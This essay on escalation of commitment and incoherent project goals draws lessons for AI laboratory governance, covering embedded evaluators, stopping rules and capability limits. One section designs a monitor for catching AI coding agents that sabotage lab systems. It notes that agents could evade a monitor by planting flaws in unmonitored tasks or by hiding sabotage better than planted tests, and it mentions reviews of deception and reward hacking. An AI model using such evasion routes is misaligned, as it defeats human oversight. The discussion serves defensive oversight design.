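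### Can ignorance of the difficulties help?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties could be useful. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill in East Pakistan that got about 85% of its raw material from one variety of bamboo. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered, as it does once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers collected bamboo from distant villages, cut other timber and started testing faster-growing plants. The planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble, because they would not have foreseen how well people would cope. Hirschman called this pair of errors the "hiding hand". People underestimate the difficulties and their own inventiveness by similar amounts, and so start useful projects that they would otherwise have refused.

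Hirschman also thought it better for problems to appear late, because managers who have already spent a great deal and staked their reputations will try harder to solve them than managers who have barely begun. Officials in East Africa abandoned a groundnut scheme after a few years, whereas a hydroelectric station in Uganda survived similar early losses and found new customers in Kenya. In the escalation experiments past spending only distorts people's judgement, but here it may have made managers more resourceful. Hirschman admitted that the power station might still have been a poor investment, and that people have to be "rather lucky" for the hidden problems to be ones they can solve.

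Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested how often people are that lucky. They compared the costs and benefits of 327 projects with their forecasts, and counted the hiding hand as benevolent when benefits exceeded the forecast by a larger percentage than costs did. A German light-rail line passed, with costs 78% above forecast and benefits 158% above, but only 22% of the projects did. On average, no type of project brought more benefits than expected, and railways carried about a third fewer passengers than forecast.

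A project can fail this test even if its net benefit is higher than forecast. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and produce benefits worth 300, but it costs 150 and produces 360. The net benefit is 210 instead of 200, yet the dam fails because its costs exceeded the forecast by 50% and its benefits by only 20%. A project that matched both forecasts exactly would fail too. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also measured benefits mainly by use in the first year, though they point out that projects with a poor first year tend to do poorly later.

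Researchers who measured success differently got different answers. *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) found that the hiding hand prevailed among 161 projects funded by the World Bank. *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams, 2023) classed it as benevolent in 33% of 43 projects, malevolent in 21%, and neither in almost half. In Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data, it was benevolent in only 18% of dams. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) agrees with critics that the hiding hand exists but denies that it is typical. That seems the safest conclusion for infrastructure. The implications for research are less clear, because research has no forecast and actual traffic to compare, and because the infrastructure data omit cancelled projects, since benefits can be measured only after a project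 opens.

Inventiveness needs some freedom. The mill's managers could look for other plants to pulp because the mill didn't specifically need bamboo. The Army required the C-130 itself, so its engineers were not free to look for a substitute.

### Criteria and ambiguous results

Michael Bowen, a management researcher, argued in 1987 that managers can't ignore bad news unless some of the news is clearly bad, and that most work on escalation had overlooked this. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, summarizes his argument that results show failure only when compared with a credible standard that existed beforehand. Without one, a decision to continue may turn out badly, but nobody can call it an error.

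Radzicki and colleagues use the example of EXPO 86, a world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its operating loss was expected to exceed $300 million. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross had presented it as a typical case of escalation. But the provincial premier told Radzicki's team that the fair was also meant to bring tourism, foreign trade and lasting improvements to the site, so a loss didn't show that it had failed. That may be true, but the premier had a reputation to protect, and it is hard to show that a project has failed to meet goals that broad.

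Experiments support Bowen's main point. In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) gave 208 students an investment task. Those who saw clearly bad results invested less than those who saw ambiguous ones. Those who had a standard for judging results also invested less when results fell below it. In *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, participants decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Those who had previously received ambiguous results increased their spending when clearly bad results arrived, while the others did not. Having a standard weakened this effect.

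Bowen's argument reasonably defends a manager who continues in good faith, but it makes an organization's failure to set a standard more serious. Checking for that failure correctly separates the Human Brain Project, which set no clear standard, from NIF and LIGO, which did. But it misses Future Combat Systems, which had a weight limit exact to the pound, and the nuclear aircraft, whose sponsors kept writing new objectives. A written criterion defines success, but it doesn't show that the requirements are compatible.

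### Shortfalls and repairs

Knowing how far a project is from its goal, and why, is another signal that favours NIF and LIGO over the Human Brain Project. But the Army also knew how overweight its vehicles were and why, and it could not remove the weight without leaving the crews unprotected. NIF's designers faced a trade-off too, giving up some compression to make the implosion stable, but the yield still rose tenfold. The signal's reliability also depends on timing. Before 2010, Livermore's simulations suggested that ignition was within reach, and a funder who relied on them would have been much too confident.

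The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish useful repairs from evasive ones. He imagines a planet that strays from the path predicted by Newton's theory. An astronomer suggests that an undiscovered planet is pulling on it. When no telescope finds the second planet, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer suggests that the satellite's instruments are misleading. The astronomer never blames Newton's laws, which Lakatos calls the "hard core" of the research programme, and revises only the assumptions around them.

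Persistence can be rational. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), one of his main examples of progress was the prediction of when and where Halley's comet would return.

Lakatos used the distinction to judge theories, but it also works fairly well for engineering. NIF's team blamed a poor shot in September 2022 on asymmetry, corrected the asymmetry, and more than doubled the yield. The Army took fuel, ammunition and passengers out of the weight calculation, a change that predicted nothing and made the limit less meaningful. That change is close to what Lakatos complained about in theorists who remove a contradiction in a "merely semantical, unscientific way".

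A programme can also degenerate while its staff keep solving problems. Lakatos thought this had happened to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to explain how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Many of the problems Carnap solved existed only because of earlier attempts at a solution. The same was true of the Army's "death spiral" of armour and engine weight. Managers can check for this by asking which of their current problems would remain if they dropped their approach.

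Lakatos thought researchers could sometimes keep working despite a contradiction. He thought Niels Bohr was right to keep using his early model of the atom, for example, even though it rested on inconsistent assumptions. Physicists could replace those assumptions later because they wanted to explain the atom rather than preserve the model. A programme can also proceed with conflicting requirements for a while, but only if somebody is free to replace one of them.

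### Why not wait a little longer?

Lakatos's standard doesn't specify when to stop. The philosopher Feyerabend pointed out that a bad period may come just before a long advance. The standard can therefore guide decisions only if it includes a time limit, and one can object to any limit by asking, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

In 1974 Peter Urbach, who had worked closely with Lakatos on the subject, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, James Flynn showed in 1987 that people scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. His finding put the environmental programme ahead and embarrassed Lakatos's supporters.

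Lakatos argued that philosophers should appraise research programmes without telling scientists or funders what to do. In his view, people could persist with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought that having a standard with no consequences was hardly different from having none.

Funders can make a better case for stopping a programme by showing that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. They don't need to show that the programme will fail. By 1961 missiles could do much of the nuclear aircraft's job, which was a good reason to stop even if the aircraft could eventually have flown. Feyerabend is still right that any time limit can end a programme too soon, as a 2020 deadline for ignition would have done at NIF. But his argument for waiting applies only if the programme could later succeed. If its requirements conflict, it can't succeed until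 somebody changes one of them.

### How organizations respond to bad news

Failure to change a plan after expert warnings is only sometimes a sign of entrenchment. The Army was entrenched, and it kept its plan although its transport engineers objected repeatedly to the weight limit. But the nuclear aircraft's sponsors changed their plans constantly, often after reviews, and the changes helped the programme continue. NIF's managers continued despite good warnings about plasma and unstable capsules, and their goal was attainable anyway. LIGO was right to continue despite Tony Tyson's warning about its sensitivity.

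How people answer a warning is more informative. LIGO's leaders could point to more sensitive detectors already in their plans, while the Army's requirements office often just restated the passage a reviewer had questioned.

Cutting a programme's content while keeping its promise is a better sign of entrenchment. The Army did this when it went from 18 systems to 14, and neither NIF nor LIGO did. OpenAI's alignment team may be another example, since several sources said it got little of its promised computing power while its four-year target stayed the same. But a funder relying on this signal would have missed the nuclear aircraft, whose sponsors changed the promise too, and the Human Brain Project, which lowered its ambitions after the revolt. A cut can also be harmless if people have found a cheaper way to do the same job, but they should then be able to explain it, and RAND found little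 explanation from the Army.

A stated order for giving up requirements would have been a misleading signal in these cases, because only the Army had anything like one. The Army put C-130 transport and low weight first and made everything else negotiable, including protection. There is no sign that NIF or LIGO had such an order, and they needed one less because each had a single main result to produce. An order helps when several demanding requirements compete, but only if it ranks the programme's purpose above its proxies.

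Whether people justify a project by its future benefits or its past spending doesn't separate productive persistence from entrenchment, because hardly anyone asks for a budget on the grounds that the last one is already spent. Army leaders talked about a faster force, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff talked about the military potential of nuclear aircraft. Funders can instead ask whether the expected result is worth the remaining cost. By that test, NIF had a good case in 2012 because its laser was already built.

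Whether someone other than its founders can end a programme is also a weak signal, because someone could in all five of the older cases. People with this power may not use it in time. Work on the nuclear aircraft continued for eight years after the National Security Council's verdict against it. Outsiders can also act before there is much evidence, as OpenAI's executives did when they closed the alignment team after ten months. Founders can end their own projects too, as MIRI's leaders did.

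### Entrenchment and incoherence are separate problems

Entrenchment concerns how an organization treats evidence, while incoherence concerns the objective itself, so either can occur without the other. Livermore was slow to give up its original design and schedule, although ignition was possible. Von Neumann was hardly entrenched, since he gave up on Hilbert's programme within three months of hearing Gödel's first result, but the programme's objective was still incoherent. Most of the signals above concern entrenchment, so a manager needs other evidence to judge whether the goal makes sense.

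One sign of incoherence is that people agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to success. Army officers could disagree this way about a 24-ton vehicle, and neuroscientists still do about the Human Brain Project. Nobody could have done so about NIF's December 2022 shot, because the definition of ignition had been in place for 25 years. This sign mainly indicates undefined success, and it also applies to complete interpretability.

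The best check for conflicting requirements is to ask for a description of one result that would meet them all, under stated assumptions about what is available. In 2012 everyone could describe the measurement that would show a capsule had ignited, and no known physics ruled ignition out, although nobody could describe a capsule that would ignite. The Army's engineers, by contrast, could show that even the lightest available design was far too heavy for a C-130. The check can raise false alarms when people overlook a possible design, and it works only after someone has stated the requirements precisely.

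Hirschman noticed another warning sign, a "comprehensive program" that gives every part the same emphasis. He thought experts who knew the real cure would propose something narrower and explain how its parts depended on one another. Nobody can carry out all of a comprehensive programme, so its designers can blame any failure on the missing parts. The Human Brain Project's six platforms fit this description reasonably well. Future Combat Systems fits less well, because the Army did explain how information was supposed to replace armour.

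### Few cases with known endings

Five cases are very few for testing seven signals. A worthless signal that sorted each case by coin toss would still sort all five correctly one time in 32. With seven such signals, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. None of the seven got a perfect score as originally worded. The improved versions, such as looking at how people answer warnings, came from studying these same cases, so it isn't surprising that they fit.

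The choice of cases is another problem. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein warn that even if a study of successful entrepreneurs finds that most are optimists, it can't show that optimism leads to success, because those who failed may have been just as optimistic. Comparing failures with successes helps, but all of these programmes are well known because of how they ended. A programme that persisted quietly and produced a mediocre result is unlikely to get a long post-mortem. Nobody can reliably list the cancelled programmes that would have succeeded, either.

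People also describe their decisions differently once they know the result. Hirschman observed that people who stumble through unexpected trouble tend to say later that they知 knew about it from the start and chose to face it bravely. Failure may encourage similar revisions. Lieutenant General Yakovac said in 2009, the year the programme ended, that the Army's vehicle was never meant to fly in a C-130, at least not in one piece. Livermore published its fullest explanation of its disappointing shots after it had achieved ignition.

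Documents written before the outcome are safer evidence. The Army engineers' warnings of 2002, Herbert York's 1959 memorandum on the nuclear aircraft and the 2012 NIF review record what people knew while they still had a decision to make. Such documents are less useful for judging motives than for judging measured shortfalls and conflicts between requirements, where anyone can repeat the calculations. Less evidence is available for the AI cases. MIRI kept most of its research from 2017 to 2020 unpublished, and OpenAI did not answer questions about its team's computing power, so outsiders may never be able to check what either organization knew when it stopped.

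## What AI laboratories can build into their governance

Remedies for escalation are easier to test than warning signs, because psychologists can try them on hundreds of people. Of the several they have tried, few have dependable effects. The tests, like Staw's original task, use goals that make sense, so an AI company that adopts the remedies still needs a separate way to check whether its own objectives do.

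### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) failed to replicate two effects that Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992. The researchers first copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then tried again with stronger instructions and more participants, and found neither effect in either attempt. In the 1992 study, people escalated less when they expected to explain how they had reached a decision, and tended to escalate more when they expected others to judge them on the outcome. The second effect is plausible, since a manager who answers for the outcome has a reason to hope for a late recovery.

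The effect of accountability may depend on timing. Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, analysed the choices of 76 students who mentored a fictional trainee through eight rounds of mostly bad reports. After each round they could keep, dismiss or transfer the trainee. Some students expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts, which made them more willing to give up on the trainee, mainly in the later rounds. Early on, students could learn more about the trainee only by continuing. Similarly, a research team may be right to ask for one more experiment, but each experiment adds to what the team has invested.

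Another common recommendation is to bring in a new manager. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, gave an invented case to 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The firm in the case had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting everything back. Continuing had the larger expected loss, 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000.

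Some participants read that they had approved the budget themselves, and others read that a predecessor had. The feedback was either praise for the judgement behind the decision or criticism that the judgement was poor and the result could be a disaster.

| Who approved the budget | Feedback | Continued | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Critical | 9 | 20 |
| Participant | Reassuring | 21 | 10 |
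| Predecessor | Critical | 15 | 15 |
| Predecessor | Reassuring | 11 | 17 |

A new manager helped only when the feedback was reassuring. In that case, 39% of new managers continued, compared with 68% of those who had made the first decision. With critical feedback, new managers continued more often than the original ones. Reassurance was also meant to be a remedy. Staw and Jerry Ross had suggested telling competent managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that they could abandon it without fearing for their careers. Among managers responsible for the decision, reassurance more than doubled the share who continued.

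Barton and colleagues concluded that firms should keep the original managers and describe disappointing results in negative terms. AI companies should be wary of this advice. Everyone in the experiment received accurate facts, but a research director depends on staff to report bad news, and staff who expect blame have a reason to hide it. The wording of the options may also explain part of the difference between the groups, because reassured participants chose between "saving" $40,000 and gambling it, while the others chose between accepting a loss and gambling.

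Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) provides better support for bringing in a new decision-maker. It tested five decision aids on senior executives with failing product launches. Better information and stopping rules that the executives had written for themselves at launch both helped little. A predetermined rule worked better, and giving the decision to somebody new worked slightly better still, though no aid removed the bias completely.

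This evidence favours having someone outside a project set its stopping rule and someone new apply it, but it is not strong because all of these decisions were hypothetical. Having an AI model decide whether to stop is not obviously better, since pairs of o4-mini readily escalated in Staw's task.

### The cost of stopping too soon

A stopping rule can also end good projects. Suppose a laboratory has 20 projects that each need another $10 million, and four of them would succeed. A review stops 80% of the failing projects but also 20% of the good ones. On average, it saves $128 million by stopping 12.8 failing projects and loses 0.8 of a success. If a success is worth $100 million, the loss is 0.8 × ($100 million − $10 million) = $72 million, so the review is worthwhile. If a success is worth $200 million, the loss is $152 million, and the laboratory would do better to let every project run.

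Research that might prevent a disaster is closer to the second case, so a rule based on poor results should be lenient with it. But if an objective's requirements conflict so that no outcome could satisfy them all, the laboratory loses nothing by giving the objective up, however valuable success would have been. The main risk is that the reviewers are wrong about the conflict.

Stopping a good project may also affect what managers do next. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one had different effects on later escalation of commitment. Companies usually find out that they persisted with a bad project, because it goes on to fail. They could learn whether they abandoned good ones by giving a few cancelled projects a small budget and seeing what happens.

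### One page for a research agenda

The Army's weight limit and the Human Brain Project's undefined goal both suggest writing a one-page statement before work starts. It would cover what the project is for, what it requires, which requirements may be relaxed, what would count as success, what would show that the requirements conflict, and who decides.

Imagine a laboratory that wants a monitor to catch AI coding agents sabotaging its software. Its page might look like this.

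| Entry | What the laboratory writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No agent sabotages the systems that train or guard our models without a person finding out |
| Requirements that may not give way | The monitor catches 95% of the sabotage that a separate team plants, and a person reads every alert |
| Requirements that may give way, in this order | The monitor covers all one million tasks that agents do each day, and the job takes no more than 20 reviewers |
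| Success | The monitor meets the requirements for 30 days on planted sabotage its builders have never seen |
| Sign of conflict | At 95% detection, the best monitor produces more alerts than the reviewers can read |
| Who decides | A research director from another department, within six months |

Suppose a laboratory runs a million tasks a day and each reviewer can read 50 alerts a day. Twenty reviewers can then read 1,000 alerts a day, so even if none of the alerts come from real sabotage, the monitor can raise a false alarm on at most one task in 1,000. The best existing monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage but raises false alarms on 2% of honest tasks. That would produce 20,000 alerts a day, enough to occupy 400 reviewers. The laboratory can therefore work out, before it hires anyone, that its requirements conflict given today's monitor.

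The laboratory could fund research on a monitor that raises a twentieth as many false alarms, but the page already lists coverage as the first requirement to give up, so it can monitor only the tasks that touch the systems named in the purpose. If there are 40,000 of those a day, the existing monitor would produce about 800 alerts, which 20 reviewers can handle. The project is then hard but achievable again, though an agent could still plant a flaw in an ordinary task, and the flawed code might later reach an important system. The laboratory should record that risk on the page so that nobody later tells customers that the monitor covers every agent.

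Without a page, the easiest way to meet the requirement would be to change what "reads" means. A manager could count a glance at a summary as reading, or have another AI system read most of the alerts. Either might be a sensible design, but the manager would be changing the requirement while keeping its name, as the Army did when it removed fuel and ammunition from a vehicle's official weight. The director who can stop the project should therefore have to approve any change to what a word on the page means.

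A page has limits. Planted sabotage is a proxy for real sabotage, and an agent might hide its own attempts better than the testers hide theirs. Exploratory work may have no sensible target at first, but a team can still write that by March it will know which of two explanations fits its data, and ask for a new page then.

### What outside assessors can question

AI companies have recently let in several groups of outsiders, who can check whether a company does what it promised and question whether the promise makes sense.

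Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the evaluator METR would have access much like an employee's. According to Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are stronger than those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which allowed any company to withdraw partway through for any reason.

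Redactions can leave outsiders with a conclusion they can't check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. That may be true, and METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

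METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it can report that a safety plan can't work. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR's main power is to publish.

OpenAI chose narrower assignments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly describe the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots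 but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

The smallest of these pilots may come closest to questioning an objective. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. If the tests miss these behaviours, a model can pass all of them and still be misaligned. Transluce can therefore find that OpenAI's success criterion is wrong, which an auditor could not do by only confirming that OpenAI had run its tests.

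Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. This would force a company to commit to something definite. It works less well when the company avoids making the most important claim, so assessors should also be able to ask for that claim. Apollo adds that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

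Government arrangements are at an earlier stage. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start without an agreed standard to check against. That is a problem for a compliance audit, but it could give a willing auditor the chance to ask what the controls are supposed to achieve.

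Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company would find it hard to drop regular audits when they became inconvenient. Whether the audits help reveal an incoherent objective depends on what the auditors check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, a company with modest promises will pass easily, and nobody will have checked whether it can keep all its promises at once.

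### Do the laboratories' own aims conflict?

Leading AI companies want to build systems beyond human ability, keep those systems under human control, and keep pace with rivals. Critics doubt they can do all three. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. At about the same time, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

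Both sides could be right about the facts they cite, since a company may sometimes slow down and still have a culture that discourages doing so. Neither a resignation nor a reassurance shows whether the three aims are compatible, so it helps to put them on a page like the one above.

The first two don't logically contradict each other. Chess programs have long played better than any person, and anyone can switch them off. For more general systems, whether the two conflict depends on what "control" means. If people must understand and approve every important decision, they can't also leave those decisions to a system whose reasons nobody can follow. If people only need to be able to correct or stop the system reliably, the aim is hard, as the research on shutdown buttons showed, but nobody has proved it impossible.

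The third aim adds a deadline that rivals set. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to test the safeguards for each new generation of its models, while a rival that skips the tests releases one every four months. After two years, the careful laboratory has released four generations and the rival six. The careful laboratory can't both finish its tests and keep pace unless it finds a way to test faster. If both laboratories accept the six-month tests, the conflict disappears. The three aims can therefore be incoherent for one laboratory acting alone but only hard for several that cooperate.

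### A proposal to limit capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes this kind of cooperation. They still call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, and they value competition because it drives progress and helps prevent concentrated power. But they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people's abilities improve.

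Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If capability and control conflict, then, capability gives way. Most of the programmes in the earlier cases never stated which requirement would give way. Altman and Brockman accept that good alignment may not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

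The proposal is less clear about what safeguards would be adequate. If the limits loosen as confidence grows, somebody has to decide whose confidence counts. OpenAI's 2023 alignment plan also didn't specify which experts had to be convinced.

The companies would also need a way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed "perplexity" as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. A limit would forbid companies to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

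Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate, but arguing that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

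Kaplan's objection is strong, and the Army's experience with its weight limit supports it. A company under a perplexity limit would have similar reason to add abilities the limit doesn't measure. But the objection applies to using perplexity alone, and companies could combine perplexity with capability tests and a record of how much reinforcement learning they use. They would still have to decide what perplexity corresponds to a given distance beyond human ability, and people are not very good at predicting text.

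### What would trigger a halt?

Some companies had already promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Time magazine reported that under the new version, the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors raced ahead.

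OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

The serious argument for these changes is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead and leave people with less control over AI than if the careful company had continued. But safeguards can't protect anyone from a race if every company reserves the right to relax them after a competitor does, because one careless release is then enough to loosen them all. The companies put keeping pace ahead of their safeguards, whereas Altman and Brockman's essay puts control first. OpenAI's position will be clearer if a rival rejects the proposed limits.

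Even with a fixed threshold, someone has to decide when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later.
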